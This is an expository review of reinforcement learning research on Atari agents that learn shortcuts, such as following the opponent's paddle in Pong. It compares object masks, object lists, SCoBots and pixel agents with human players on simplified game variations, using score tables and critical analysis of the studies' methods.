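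The first two rows are a matched pair, which earlier work lacked. The agents had the same network, learning algorithm and amount of training, and both saw the opponent. Only the background differed, and that changed the score by 24 points, or 19 with sticky actions. No one had told the agents with object masks to ignore the opponent.

The ranking among the masks is much less certain. Object masks rank first without sticky actions, and planes rank first with them. Without sticky actions the game is deterministic, so an agent that always picks its highest-ranked action plays the same game ten times. The thirty test games may therefore include only three distinct games, which would make the narrow interval around 20.00 look more precise than it is. The intervals for binary masks and planes run from a narrow defeat to a near-perfect win. Such wide intervals would be expected if some of the three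 trained agents had learned to follow the ball and others had not.

*Balancing Abstraction and Spatial Relationships for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a shorter conference paper by Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, supports this reading. It reports ordinary means with standard deviations. Against the lazy opponent, object masks scored 8.60 ± 6.50 and binary masks 7.17 ± 10.89, while the pixel agent scored −10.17 and the object-list agent −17.63. The paper's scores on unaltered games resemble the sticky-action results. In Frostbite, for instance, its pixel agent averaged 294, close to the 296 with sticky actions and far from the 47 without them. The 8.60 should therefore be compared with the 12.06 in the table rather than the 20.00. Masks clearly raised the average score, but they did not reliably produce an agent that ignores the opponent.

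Some pixel agents also did well against the lazy opponent. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues tested C51, a relative of DQN that predicts a whole distribution of future rewards for each action instead of only their average. Their C51 agents, which another group had trained on the plain screen, scored 18.00 against the lazy opponent, with an interval from 16 to 19. An agent that only lined up with a stationary paddle could hardly score that high. With sticky actions, however, C51 scored only 1.25, and its score in ordinary Pong also fell, from 20.81 to 10.75. Against the lazy opponent, DQN scored 3.44 without sticky actions and −3.94 with them. The C51 result suggests that even masks may not be necessary in Pong, but a little randomness easily disrupts the agent.

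### Why a black background might help

It is not obvious why masks should help in Pong, since they leave the misleading cue in place and the background is almost plain. Besides the playing field, they hide little more than the borders and the score.

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues explain the result partly by how easily a network can pick out each feature. They draw on *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. Hermann and colleagues built artificial classification tasks with two features and varied both properties. Networks with just one hidden layer tended to rely too much on the more available feature, even when the other predicted the answer better. Linear models showed little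 of this bias.

In Pong, the opponent's paddle predicts the ball's height almost perfectly and is easier to see than the ball. On the original screen, a paddle measures 4 by 16 pixels and the ball 2 by 4, so the paddle covers eight times the area. When the image is shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, the ball has an area of less than two pixels and partly blends into the field around it. A black background gives the ball more contrast. On this account, masks help by making the ball easier to detect, while the paddle remains a misleading cue that is just as predictive as before.

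The second part of the explanation is about locality. Convolutional networks combine nearby pixels first, which should favour what is close to the agent's own paddle, including the ball just before it arrives. The standard Atari network has three convolutional layers with filters 8, 4 and 3 pixels wide, which move in steps of 4, 2 and 1. The width of the image patch that influences one unit grows from layer to layer:

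$$8 \;\rightarrow\; 8 + 3\times 4 = 20 \;\rightarrow\; 20 + 2\times 8 = 36 .$$

A unit in the last convolutional layer therefore receives input from a patch 36 pixels wide. It can respond to the ball being just above the agent's paddle, but it can't cover both paddles, which are about 65 pixels apart. The network can compare the paddles' heights only in its later, fully connected layers. In an object list, by contrast, the heights of the ball and the opponent are each a single number, and the network can use either equally easily.

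Locality cannot be the whole explanation, because the pixel agent has the same convolutional layers and still lost to the lazy opponent. Locality may help only once the ball is easy to see. Availability alone doesn't explain the results either. Planes put the ball in its own image, which should make it very easy to find, but without sticky actions they did worse than object masks. A more direct test would be to brighten the ball in the ordinary image and change nothing else.

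The masks may also contain information that the screen lacks, because OCAtari lists objects even when they have briefly vanished, as Delfosse and colleagues noted. If the ball flickers off the screen for a frame, a binary mask can still show a white rectangle where it should be, and an object mask can show a small patch of the playing field on black. An agent that sees the ball more reliably gains less from following the opponent. This could account for part of the difference between masks and pixels, but not for all the results, because the agent given the object list still followed the opponent, even though that list comes from the same memory.

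### Recoloured games

Masks made the largest difference when only colours or shapes changed. Each cell gives the score on the original game, then the score on the variation.

| Change | Screen image | Object masks | Binary masks | Class masks | Planes | Object list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, red and blue boxers | 96.3 → −2.4 | 97.1 → 76.8 | 98.6 → 96.2 | 97.4 → 96.9 | 99.1 → 98.5 | 100 → 100 |
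| Breakout, redder paddle and ball | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 | 271 → 289 | 380 → 374 | 49 → 47 |
| Freeway, black cars | 31.8 → 23.1 | 33.1 → 22.4 | 33.0 → 33.4 | 32.4 → 32.6 | 33.2 → 33.3 | 30.4 → 30.3 |
| River Raid, second colour set | 7,849 → 393 | 7,939 → 7,674 | 8,077 → 8,179 | 8,160 → 8,164 | 7,954 → 7,995 | 3,934 → 3,583 |
| Amidar, player drawn as a paint roller | 565 → 150 | 491 → 323 | 520 → 541 | 449 → 439 | 526 → 527 | 199 → 202 |

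The four columns on the right are weak evidence of what the agents learned, because those inputs contain no colours and OCAtari finds a recoloured boxer as easily as the original one. A detector trained on the original screens, however, might miss a red boxer, and the mask would then hide the boxer from the agent.

In *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) describe an overlooked weakness of methods that remove information from an agent's input, which is that nobody knows in advance how well the removal function will work on new observations. Their method instead learns the mask as part of the policy network's attention weights. In OCCAM's experiments, recolouring had virtually no effect on the removal function, so these tests were unusually easy for the masks.

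The object-mask column is more informative because those agents do see colours. In Boxing they kept about four-fifths of their score while the pixel agents lost all of theirs, so hiding the background made the network less sensitive to the colour of objects it could still see. But in the conference paper, the same kind of agent kept only about half of its Boxing score, 45.37 out of 93.07, and its results varied widely.

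In Freeway with black cars, object masks did no better than pixels. Black cars barely contrast with a blacked-out screen, so the mask probably made them harder to see. Choosing black as the background colour also means making an assumption about the objects' colours.

### When the background is part of the game

OCAtari's developers did not count walls, mazes or riverbanks as objects, so OCCAM hides them too. This has little effect on scores as long as the layout stays the same. The mask agents beat the pixel agent in Ms. Pac-Man without seeing the maze. In a separate comparison, removing the maze, the river in River Raid or the skier's orientation in Skiing from the input did not noticeably lower scores. The researchers note that an agent can learn the river's course by playing River Raid. Its policy then depends on a layout that it cannot see.

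| Change | Screen image | Object masks | Binary masks | Class masks | Planes | Object list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River Raid, straight river | 7,849 → 6,689 | 7,939 → 2,904 | 8,077 → 2,705 | 8,160 → 2,833 | 7,954 → 2,932 | 3,934 → 3,063 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, second maze | 3,174 → 168 | 5,880 → 435 | 4,833 → 426 | 4,549 → 384 | 7,188 → 264 | 1,697 → 73 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 543 → 579 | 906 → 484 | 912 → 705 | 802 → 318 | 988 → 798 | 378 → 398 |
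| Freeway, cars stopped at the edge | 31.8 → 7.3 | 33.1 → 0 | 33.0 → 0 | 32.4 → 5.1 | 33.2 → 7.8 | 30.4 → 0 |
| Amidar, enemies drawn as pigs | 565 → 555 | 491 → 352 | 520 → 531 | 449 → 526 | 526 → 108 | 199 → 322 |

River Raid is the strongest case against masking. On a straight river of constant width, the pixel agent kept 85% of its score, while the mask agents kept 33% to 37%. DQN's score rose from 8,987 to 13,066 on the straight river, so it is not harder, at least for an agent that can see it. Because masking blacked out the banks, the mask agents had to memorize where the river turns. This worked in training but failed when the river changed, so hiding the background had created a shortcut.

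In Ms. Pac-Man, the pixel agents could see the walls but did no better on the second maze than the mask agents. All six kinds of agent lost more than 90% of their score there. The binary-mask agents did best on the fourth maze, but their 664 points were only about a seventh of their original score. Seeing the walls evidently doesn't help an agent that has only needed to learn one maze.

In Freeway with stopped cars, the chicken only has to walk up the screen, but the agents with object masks, binary masks or an object list all scored 0, which means that the chicken typically never got across. These agents may have learned to wait for a traffic pattern that never appears here. C51, which sees the plain screen, scored 33.12, and MDQN, another DQN variant, scored 40.00 in the sticky-action tests. In this game the learning algorithm seems to have mattered more than the input, and an experiment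 with PPO alone would not have shown this.

Planes failed in a different way in Amidar when the enemies were redrawn as pigs. The enemies behaved as before, yet planes lost about four-fifths of their score while binary masks lost nothing. This is probably because OCAtari lists pigs as a separate type. The enemies would then disappear from the plane where the network had always seen them and appear on one that had been empty throughout training, or on none at all. Class masks also encode types, but they show a new type as another shade in the same picture, and their score didn't fall. If this explanation is right, planes failed because sorting objects by name made the policy depend on a distinction that was irrelevant to the task.

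Agents given object masks can also do worse than agents given pixels when objects change places. In the conference paper, the researchers swapped the two boxers' positions in Boxing. Agents averaged 56.70 points with pixels, 41.30 with binary masks, 36.40 with the object list and −6.10 with object masks. The standard deviations range from about 35 to 58 points, so the order is uncertain, but agents didn't solve the problem with any of the inputs.

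Blüml, Dillies and colleagues acknowledge on a conference poster that "abstraction alone is not enough", because agents with masks remain vulnerable to changes in how a game works. When Blüml, Tatai and colleagues tested the same trained agents again in May 2025, they also found that object information helped mainly against visual changes.

### Masks, lists and the networks behind them

OCCAM's Pong results are good evidence that an agent can largely avoid the shortcut without a symbolic policy or an object list. They are not evidence that it can do so without object extraction, because every mask starts from OCAtari's bounding boxes. OCAtari needs a separate memory map for each game, so it is the kind of domain-specific extraction pipeline that the researchers say their method does not require. A learned detector could replace it in principle, but they did not test one.

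OCAtari's bounding boxes are imperfect even in Pong. *PoE-World* (2025), which learns models of games as collections of small programs, had to fix OCAtari's object detection and bounding boxes for that game. Such errors could affect masks, object lists and symbolic policies alike, so they don't favour any side of the dispute.

The failure of the object list is harder to interpret. The list contains each object's type, position and size, so a program could use it to calculate the distances between objects or even draw the planes. Planes and list therefore contain nearly the same information about a frame. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues attribute the list's weak results to excessive compression, which they say removes spatial relationships, but information lost from each frame can't explain most of the difference between 12.44 and −21.00. The three remaining candidates are the form of the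 input, the network that processes it and the number of frames.

| Comparison | Information | Form | Network | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen image and object masks | differs | same | same | same |
| Binary masks and planes | differs (types) | nearly the same | nearly the same | same |
| Planes and object list | nearly the same | differs | differs | differs |

To separate these causes, the researchers would have had to train more agents, such as an ordinary multilayer network on flattened binary masks or a network that first compares neighbouring objects on the list. If the agent with flattened masks also failed against the lazy opponent, convolution would probably explain the masks' success, and the list's failure would have little to do with its symbolic form.

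The list agent also played several unaltered games poorly. It scored 49 in Breakout, where the pixel agent scored 290, and about half as much as the pixel agent in River Raid and Ms. Pac-Man. Its failures on altered versions of those games are therefore weak evidence about symbols. Poor play can't explain its failure in Pong, because it won the unaltered game 21 to 0 and lost the altered version by the same score.

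Unpruned SCoBots, which also received the distances between objects, had relied on the opponent too. Two studies with different inputs thus suggest that describing the objects in numbers does not prevent the shortcut, at least when a neural network learns the policy.

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues compared their masks only with an unpruned list. A fairer test of symbolic policies would have included one that someone had inspected and repaired, such as the SCoBots agent without the opponent or the INTERPRETER program with one variable changed. Masks have the advantage that nobody needs to know about the shortcut beforehand. But if a mask agent scores 8 instead of 20, nobody can tell from its weights which cue it used, and there is no line of code to correct.

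### Learned objects and the 2026 version

Other groups have since worked on the missing extraction step. *SegDAC* (Brown and Berseth, 2025) feeds a reinforcement learning agent the output of ready-made segmentation models, which divide an image into objects. This avoids training the agent to reconstruct its images. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang et al., 2026) needs people to mark objects in only a few frames and uses no privileged information such as the console's memory. On an Atari benchmark that limits the amount of play, its agent clearly outperformed the same kind of agent without object information. This result concerns learning speed and doesn't show whether masks from a learned extractor would protect an agent from the Pong shortcut.

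The OCCAM team has since shifted its focus to planes, which it now calls object channels. In *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2026) report that these channels make agents substantially more robust to altered games without further training, while scores on the original games remain competitive. Agents given both the channels and the raw screen image were also more robust than agents given only the image, and learned from less experience.

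The background stays visible in that combination, so the improvement cannot come from hiding it. The result fits the idea that networks take shortcuts partly because the right objects are hard to pick out, and that pointing them out is enough to reduce the problem. But object channels also sort the objects by type, so the 2026 version relies more on naming than the 2025 version that did best against the lazy opponent, which used object masks.

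## Agents and people on simplified games (May 2025)

OCCAM's tests covered 12 games and had no human scores for the altered versions. A month later, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues published a larger comparison. They tested six kinds of pixel agent and six kinds of object-based agent on 32 variations of 17 games, and paid people to play 15 of these variations. People mostly did better on the altered versions, while the pixel agents did much worse on most of them. Object-based agents coped well with new colours but also failed on most changes to the gameplay.

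The paper's title says that such agents "are not even close to Human Intelligence". A footnote defines intelligence narrowly, as the ability to adapt to structural simplifications that people handle easily. Blüml and colleagues list the paper as a preprint and presented it at two workshops in 2025.

### Why easier versions make a better test

Rearranging the formula for Farebrother and colleagues' harder modes gives

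$$\text{failure to transfer} = \text{drop in score} - \text{difficulty}.$$

A large drop in score on a harder version of a game may reflect only a small failure to transfer, because the difficulty is positive and usually unknown. On a simplified version, the difficulty is zero or negative, so the failure is at least as large as the drop. Suppose an agent and a competent player both score 30 on ordinary Freeway, but when the cars stand still, the player scores 41 and the agent 0. The agent's score drops by 30 points, the difficulty is 30 − 41 = −11, and the failure to transfer is 30 − (−11) = 41 points.

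Researchers still have to show that the modified game is easier. Farebrother and colleagues tested this with agents trained on the modified game, but that doesn't work when training fails, as it did in Kangaroo without dangers. Blüml and colleagues tested it with people instead.

The researchers chose the 15 variations for the human study because they expected people to do well on them and most agents had done badly. The number of failures among these 15 therefore doesn't show how often agents fail on simplifications in general.

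### The human study

The researchers recruited English-speaking adults online, aged 18 to 73. They avoided professional players, who might do well at any video game. Each participant played one game. They read a description of its goal, scoring and controls, practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, were tested on it for another 15, and then played the variation for 15 minutes. Participants earned £7 plus a bonus of up to £3 for high scores.

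In total, 160 people completed the study. The researchers excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical problems, which left 128 people according to the set-up and the appendix, but 134 according to the results section. Either way, there were only about nine people per game.

The table shows each score on the original game and then on the variation. PPO and IMPALA are pixel agents. IMPALA trains with many copies of the agent playing in parallel.

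| Game and change | Random play | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar, player drawn as a paint roller | 2 → 1 | 115 → 360 | 1,052 → 271 | 1,215 → 205 |
| Asterix, player becomes Obelix | 219 → 2,063 | 1,358 → 20,384 | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 |
| Bank Heist, two police cars | 13 → 0 | 269 → 242 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 |
| Bowling, only the top two pins | 63 → 90 | 110 → 192 | 67 → 80 | 45 → 62 |
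| Boxing, red player | 1.5 → 1.1 | −2.8 → −0.9 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 1.3 → 1.0 | 8.4 → 10.3 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Freeway, stopped cars | 0 → 0.5 | 17.7 → 35.8 | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite, floes stand still | 71 → 8 | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo, no danger | 0 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, other maze | 244 → 202 | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
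| Pong, lazy opponent | −20.6 → −20.6 | −15.2 → −12.2 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| River Raid, restricted firing | 1,534 → 520 | 2,407 → 13,223 | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 70 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 138 → 126 | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Star Gunner, no mountains | 675 → 656 | 2,436 → 2,937 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 |

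People's average scores rose in 13 games, and more than fivefold in four of them. In Bank Heist they fell by 27 points, which could easily be chance, since the 95% interval for people on the original game runs from 98 to 506. The Bank Heist variation replaces two banks with police cars that chase the player but raises the reward for robbing a bank, so the result depends on how well someone can escape.

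In Ms. Pac-Man, people's scores fell by about a third in the new maze. Blüml and colleagues suggest that players were tired, since most players' scores had already dropped between practice and the first test. They also suggest that players had settled on a safe route that didn't work in the new maze, which would mean that people over-specialise too. They still count all 15 variations as simplifications, although on these data the Ms. Pac-Man maze doesn't meet their own definition.

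The variation always came last, and no group played the original twice, so practice may have contributed to the smaller gains in Boxing, Breakout and Pong. Practice is unlikely to explain a fivefold increase.

People could also learn during their 15 minutes on the variation, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. In an earlier study, Gershman and co-authors report that people learn to play Atari games well in minutes, whereas the best agents need hundreds of hours. The human scores are therefore good evidence about difficulty, but they make people look better than agents at transferring what they already know.

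### How the pixel agents did

PPO outscored the participants on 12 of the 15 original games but on only two of the variations, Space Invaders and Star Gunner. This result doesn't depend on how scores are normalised.

The other pixel agents were DQN, C51, MDQN, IMPALA and i-DQN, a DQN variant that learns a chain of value estimates, each the target for the next. Other groups had already trained most of these agents. Across all 32 variations, the human-normalised scores of five of the six kinds of pixel agent fell by between 1.0 and 1.4. IMPALA's score fell by only 0.5 and stayed above the expert level on average.

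IMPALA still lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games in the human study. One was Bowling, where its raw score rose from 45 to 62. The random-play score rose from 63 to 90, so the performance-change formula, which subtracts random play, turns this improvement into a loss of 57%. The above-expert average is equally fragile. When each game's variations are averaged, IMPALA beat the expert reference in only five of these 15 games, but some of those five scores were high enough to pull up even a trimmed average.

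IMPALA's most interesting result is in Pong, where it scored 6 against the lazy opponent and 9 in the ordinary game, with overlapping intervals. It received the plain screen, with no masks or object list. Like OCCAM's result with C51, this suggests that an agent doesn't need object information to avoid depending completely on the opponent's paddle, although IMPALA was mediocre even at the ordinary game.

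Blüml and colleagues offer two explanations for IMPALA's robustness but test neither. In their results they point to its more complex network, and later to its training method, which collects experience in parallel, corrects for outdated experience and changes the policy more smoothly. According to the main text, the PPO agents use the standard Atari network, but according to the appendix they use an IMPALA-style one. If the appendix is right, the type of network can't explain much of the difference between PPO and IMPALA.

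Some edits also change how players earn points. When the player becomes Obelix in Asterix, random play earns nine times as much as in the original game. In River Raid with restricted firing, players can shoot only in critical situations and earn points by dodging enemies, so part of people's large gain there comes from a new source of points. Subtracting each version's random score can't correct for a change that rewards skilled play more.

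The average over 32 variations has clearer problems, because people played only 15 of them. One version of River Raid takes away 80 points for shooting a fuel depot, which normally earns 20. Every kind of agent tested on it lost between 47% and 61% of its raw score. These agents had correctly learned the original reward, and nothing on the screen showed that it had changed. In a version of Freeway with one randomly chosen car stopped, all 12 kinds of agent fell to between 15 and 24 points. Such a uniform loss suggests that the stopped car gets in the way. Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a drop can be hard to interpret without a common scale of difficulty.

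### What object information added

The object-based agents were those using OCCAM's four kinds of mask, the "Semantic Vector" agent, which is a neural network given a list of objects, and SCoBots, whose inputs also include relations such as distances. Blüml and colleagues say the SCoBots are based on decision trees, which would make them the only agents in the study with a readable policy.

Four of the 15 variations (Amidar, Asterix, Boxing and Breakout) mainly change how something looks, and the other 11 change the gameplay. To show how much the object information helped, the table gives the number of games in which each agent outscored the human participants.

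| Agent | Appearance (4 games), original | Appearance, variation | Gameplay (11 games), original | Gameplay, variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on pixels | 4 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| IMPALA on pixels | 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Binary masks | 3 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Planes | 4 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Object list | 3 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| SCoBots | 3 | 2 | 7 | 3 |

Masks protected agents almost completely against changes in appearance, as they did in OCCAM's recolouring tests, which were equally easy. When gameplay changed, none of these agents beat beginners in more than three of 11 games, and SCoBots beat them in no more games than planes or IMPALA did.

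The paper's case for SCoBots rests on relative losses. It reports that they lost 20% overall, the least of any agent, and less than 30% on nine of the 15 games. But the 20% is a drop of 0.2 on the human-normalised scale. SCoBots average about 0.5 on that scale in the original games, so they lost more than a third of their score.

In three of the nine games, Amidar, Boxing and Breakout, the edit changes only colours or shapes. In a fourth, Asterix, it makes points easier to earn. Low starting scores also help. In Breakout, SCoBots scored 21 both before and after the colour change, while planes scored 371 before and 390 after. In Amidar, SCoBots stayed at 116, about a tenth of PPO's original score.

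| Game and change | Binary masks | Planes | Object list | SCoBots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist, two police cars | 1,192 → 0 | 1,154 → 0 | 1,163 → 61 | 720 → 108 |
| Bowling, only the top two pins | 70 → 98 | 99 → 98 | 99 → 8 | 51 → 0 |
| Frostbite, floes stand still | 290 → 4 | 278 → 28 | 2,821 → 60 | 1,931 → 70 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, other maze | 4,227 → 548 | 6,211 → 294 | 4,583 → 210 | 3,620 → 90 |
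| Pong, lazy opponent | 19 → 12 | 19 → 17 | 19 → −20 | 16 → 17 |
| River Raid, restricted firing | 7,958 → 1,677 | 7,990 → 1,864 | 2,175 → 200 | 2,230 → 2,741 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 732 → 0 | 2,013 → 0 | 293 → 0 | 293 → 0 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 826 → 589 | 1,557 → 1,555 | 278 → 239 | 335 → 266 |

Low starting scores don't fully explain the SCoBots results, though. In River Raid with restricted firing, SCoBots had both the highest score of all the agents and the smallest relative loss. In Pong, they beat the lazy opponent by 17 points, while the network that took an object list as input lost by 20.

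The Pong result would be important if the SCoBots had learned to follow the ball without help. But in 2024 only pruned SCoBots avoided the shortcut, and Blüml and colleagues don't state which inputs theirs used. If someone had already removed the opponent from the inputs, the score of 17 shows again that this repair works, but isn't evidence that readable policies avoid the shortcut by themselves. The agents also differ from the published ones in other ways, scoring 0 in ordinary Kangaroo, where unguided SCoBots scored 2,777 in 2024.

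The mask agents had only a fifth of the pixel-based PPO agents' training, which probably explains part of PPO's lead on some original games. Shorter training could also have helped the mask agents on the variations, by giving them less time to over-specialise. In OCCAM's experiment, where every agent trained for 40 million frames, the pixel agent lost to the lazy opponent by 7 points with sticky actions, compared with 15 here. Blüml and colleagues mention the difference in training but do not correct for it. Masks had a large advantage in OCCAM's experiment even with equal training, so the conclusion about Pong still holds. For games that OCCAM did not test, such as Star Gunner, there is no equal-training comparison to check the results against.

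### Freeway, Kangaroo and Boxing

Three of the games show how differently agents can fail. The "stopped at the edge" column covers the second of two Freeway versions with stationary cars, which differ in where the cars stand.

| Agent | Freeway, ordinary | Freeway, stopped | Freeway, stopped at the edge | Kangaroo, ordinary | Kangaroo, no danger | Boxing, ordinary | Boxing, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
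| DQN | 27 | 0 | 6 | 9,669 | 19 | 92 | 47 |
| C51 | 32 | 0 | 34 | 7,456 | 6 | 77 | −16 |
| MDQN | 34 | 0.4 | 40 | 13,588 | 81 | 95 | 46 |
| i-DQN | 33 | 0 | 0 | 14,269 | 15 | 96 | 67 |
| PPO | 31 | 7.6 | 39 | 13,525 | 0 | 99 | 57 |
| IMPALA | 33 | 35 | 11 | 6,244 | 0 | 94 | 94 |
| Object masks | 33 | 0 | 0 | 112 | 0 | 94 | −53 |
| Binary masks | 33 | 0 | 0 | 8,425 | 0 | 96 | −65 |
| Class masks | 32 | 32 | 7 | 112 | 0 | 94 | 29 |
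| Planes | 33 | 19 | 22 | 1,800 | 0 | 97 | 37 |
| Object list | 31 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87 | −35 |
| SCoBots | 30 | 41 | 41 | 0 | 0 | 51 | 63 |
| People | 17.7 | 35.8 | not tested | 460 | 2,431 | −2.8 | not tested |

In Freeway, stopping the cars makes crossing trivial, yet seven of the 12 kinds of agent scored less than 1 in the first version. Scores changed greatly in the second version, where the cars were parked in different places. MDQN rose from 0.4 to 40 and C51 from 0 to 34, but IMPALA fell from 35 to 11. If these agents had failed only because they needed to see the cars move, both versions should have hurt them equally.

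More likely, the agents got stuck. Suppose an agent wrongly chooses to wait at one position. In ordinary traffic the cars move on, the screen changes and the agent soon chooses something else. When the cars are stopped, the screen stays the same after the agent waits, so it waits again, possibly until the game ends. A bad choice that would delay the agent by a fraction of a second in the original game can then lose it every point. Whether this happens depends on where the cars are stopped.

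SCoBots crossed freely in both versions and scored 41. The network given an object list scored 0 in both, although its objects also came from OCAtari. The two agents differ in the relations they use, their type of policy and possibly which objects a person selected for them. The result therefore shows that an agent can behave correctly here using object information, but not which of these differences mattered.

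In Kangaroo without danger, pixel agents fell from thousands of points to almost none, because the monkeys they had punched for points were gone. Blüml and colleagues reasonably call this a misalignment between the agents' goals and people's. But the agents had followed the game's reward correctly and had not mistaken a misleading cue for a useful one. The participants had also read the goal before they started, while the agents had only the score to learn from.

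Kangaroo provides little information about symbols. SCoBots and the object-list agent scored 0 on the original game, so their unchanged score on the simplified version does not show robustness. Only the agents using binary masks and planes scored many points on the original, and they lost all of them on the simplified version. Seaquest without enemies is similarly uninformative, because all six kinds of object-based agent scored 0 once there was nothing to shoot.

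In Boxing, the edit swaps the two boxers' starting positions. No one tested people on it, but the rules are the same for both sides, so there is no obvious reason it should be harder. IMPALA played as well as before, and the pixel-based PPO agent still won clearly. Agents with object masks, binary masks or an object list lost badly, so removing the background did not help them here. The exact ranking is uncertain because agents with binary masks scored −65 in this test but averaged 41 in OCCAM's conference paper.

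SCoBots scored 63, slightly more than in ordinary Boxing. This may be because they receive the distance between the boxers, whereas masks and plain object lists give positions on the screen. A network given only positions may have to learn when to punch separately for each side of the ring. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) fits this explanation, reporting losses on HackAtari of 30% with absolute coordinates and 4% with coordinates relative to the player.

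### A false cue or an unfamiliar screen

Blüml and colleagues attribute the failures to shortcuts, and their poster states without qualification that "RL agents learn shortcuts!" They accept that a drop in performance on a harder version of a game might only show poor adaptation. They argue that a simplification rules out difficulty as the cause, so a drop must show that the agent chose its actions for the wrong reasons. But an easier version can also be unfamiliar to the agent, and that could explain the drop instead.

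Let $t$ be the information that the task requires, such as the ball's height, and $c$ another feature of the screen, such as the opponent's height. If $c = f(t)$ throughout training, rewards correct the policy $\pi(t, c)$ only for pairs of the form $(t, f(t))$. A variation presents other pairs, and the agent can go wrong in two ways:

- It follows the false cue. It chooses the action that would be right if $c$ still had its usual relation to $t$.
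- It meets an unfamiliar state. Training never settled what to do there, and the network's output happens to be bad.

An agent's score falls both when it follows a false cue and when it meets an unfamiliar state, but the mistakes differ. An agent that follows a false cue makes predictable mistakes. In Pong, for example, it moves its paddle to roughly the height where the opponent stopped. Mistakes in unfamiliar states tend to vary between training runs and to depend on details irrelevant to the task.

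Pong belongs to the first group, given the earlier evidence from the hidden opponent and the decision tree. Freeway fits the second group much better, given how the scores changed with the positions of the stopped cars. Boxing with swapped positions probably fits the second group too. Kangaroo shows a third kind of failure, because the edit removed the reward that the agents had learned to collect.

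Recoloured games are harder to classify. A network that finds its own boxer by shade of grey is using a shortcut, because that cue never failed in training but a new colour breaks it without changing the task. However, the recoloured screen is also new to the network, so it's impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the network confused the two boxers or just responded erratically.

HackAtari makes the distinction difficult because it changes games by editing the console's memory. According to *JAXtari* (2026), which shares several authors with the 2025 study, such edits mostly disable parts of a game, for example by stopping the monkeys in Kangaroo from appearing. They tend to produce empty or motionless screens that an agent has never seen. In JAXtari's rewritten games, researchers can also move the ladders or turn bonuses into penalties, and PPO agents mostly lost points on this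 wider range of changes too. *JAXtari* calls such losses a "proxy" for generalisation, which is more cautious than the claim on the poster. It still offers only two interpretations, that an agent has learned the task's causal structure or that it relies on brittle rules of thumb.

Researchers would have to record the agents' actions as well as their scores to separate the effects of false cues from those of unfamiliar states. They could stop Pong's opponent at several heights and measure where the agent's paddle goes, or check where Freeway's chicken stops on the road. A decision tree would make this easier, because a person could trace its choices for stationary cars without running the game. Blüml and colleagues published only scores for their SCoBots, so we don't know which rules the SCoBots used to get the chicken across the road.

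## Whether programs or their inputs explain better generalisation (June 2025)

In Freeway with stopped cars, SCoBots succeeded where a network with an object list failed, but the two differed in their inputs as well as their policies. The same problem affects the broader claim that policies written as programs cope better with unfamiliar situations than neural networks. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a theoretical paper on programs for grid worlds, treats this as an expectation that needs further study. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025), Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues revisited four studies behind the claim and changed how the neural networks were trained.

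Their tests use car racing, grid puzzles and driving out of a parking space rather than Atari games, but their method also applies to the Atari dispute. Before attributing an advantage to a program's form, researchers can give the network the program's inputs or a more suitable reward and see whether the advantage remains.

### Car racing

The first two studies used TORCS, a racing simulator in which an agent reads 29 sensors and controls the steering and accelerator. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to drive and then searched for a short program that imitates it. One resulting program sets the accelerator from recent readings $h$ of the engine-speed sensor:

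$$3.97\,(\epsilon - h_t) + 0.01\sum_{i=0}^{4}(\epsilon - h_{t-i}) + 48.79\,(h_{t-1} - h_t).$$

The three terms respond to the current difference from a target speed $\epsilon$, the accumulated difference, and the latest change. The target is 0.44 when the car is almost exactly on the centre line and 0.40 otherwise, so the program uses two of the 29 sensors. The researchers had prescribed this type of formula in advance. Without that restriction, their search found no program within twelve hours that could complete a lap.

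The network was faster on the training tracks but crashed on all four new ones, while the program finished on all of them. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the program coped with sharper bends because it drove more slowly. They tested this by changing the network's reward. For a car moving forward at speed $V$, at an angle $\theta$ to the track and a distance $d$ from its centre line, the reward at each step is

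$$V\,(\beta\cos\theta - |\sin\theta| - |d|).$$

The original reward has $\beta = 1$ and the cautious one $\beta = 0.5$. If the car is on the centre line but points 30 degrees away from the track's direction, the bracket is 0.37 with the original reward and −0.07 with the cautious one. Driving faster in that position therefore increases the original reward and decreases the cautious one.

| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
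|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (10 of 13 runs) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (9 of 13) |
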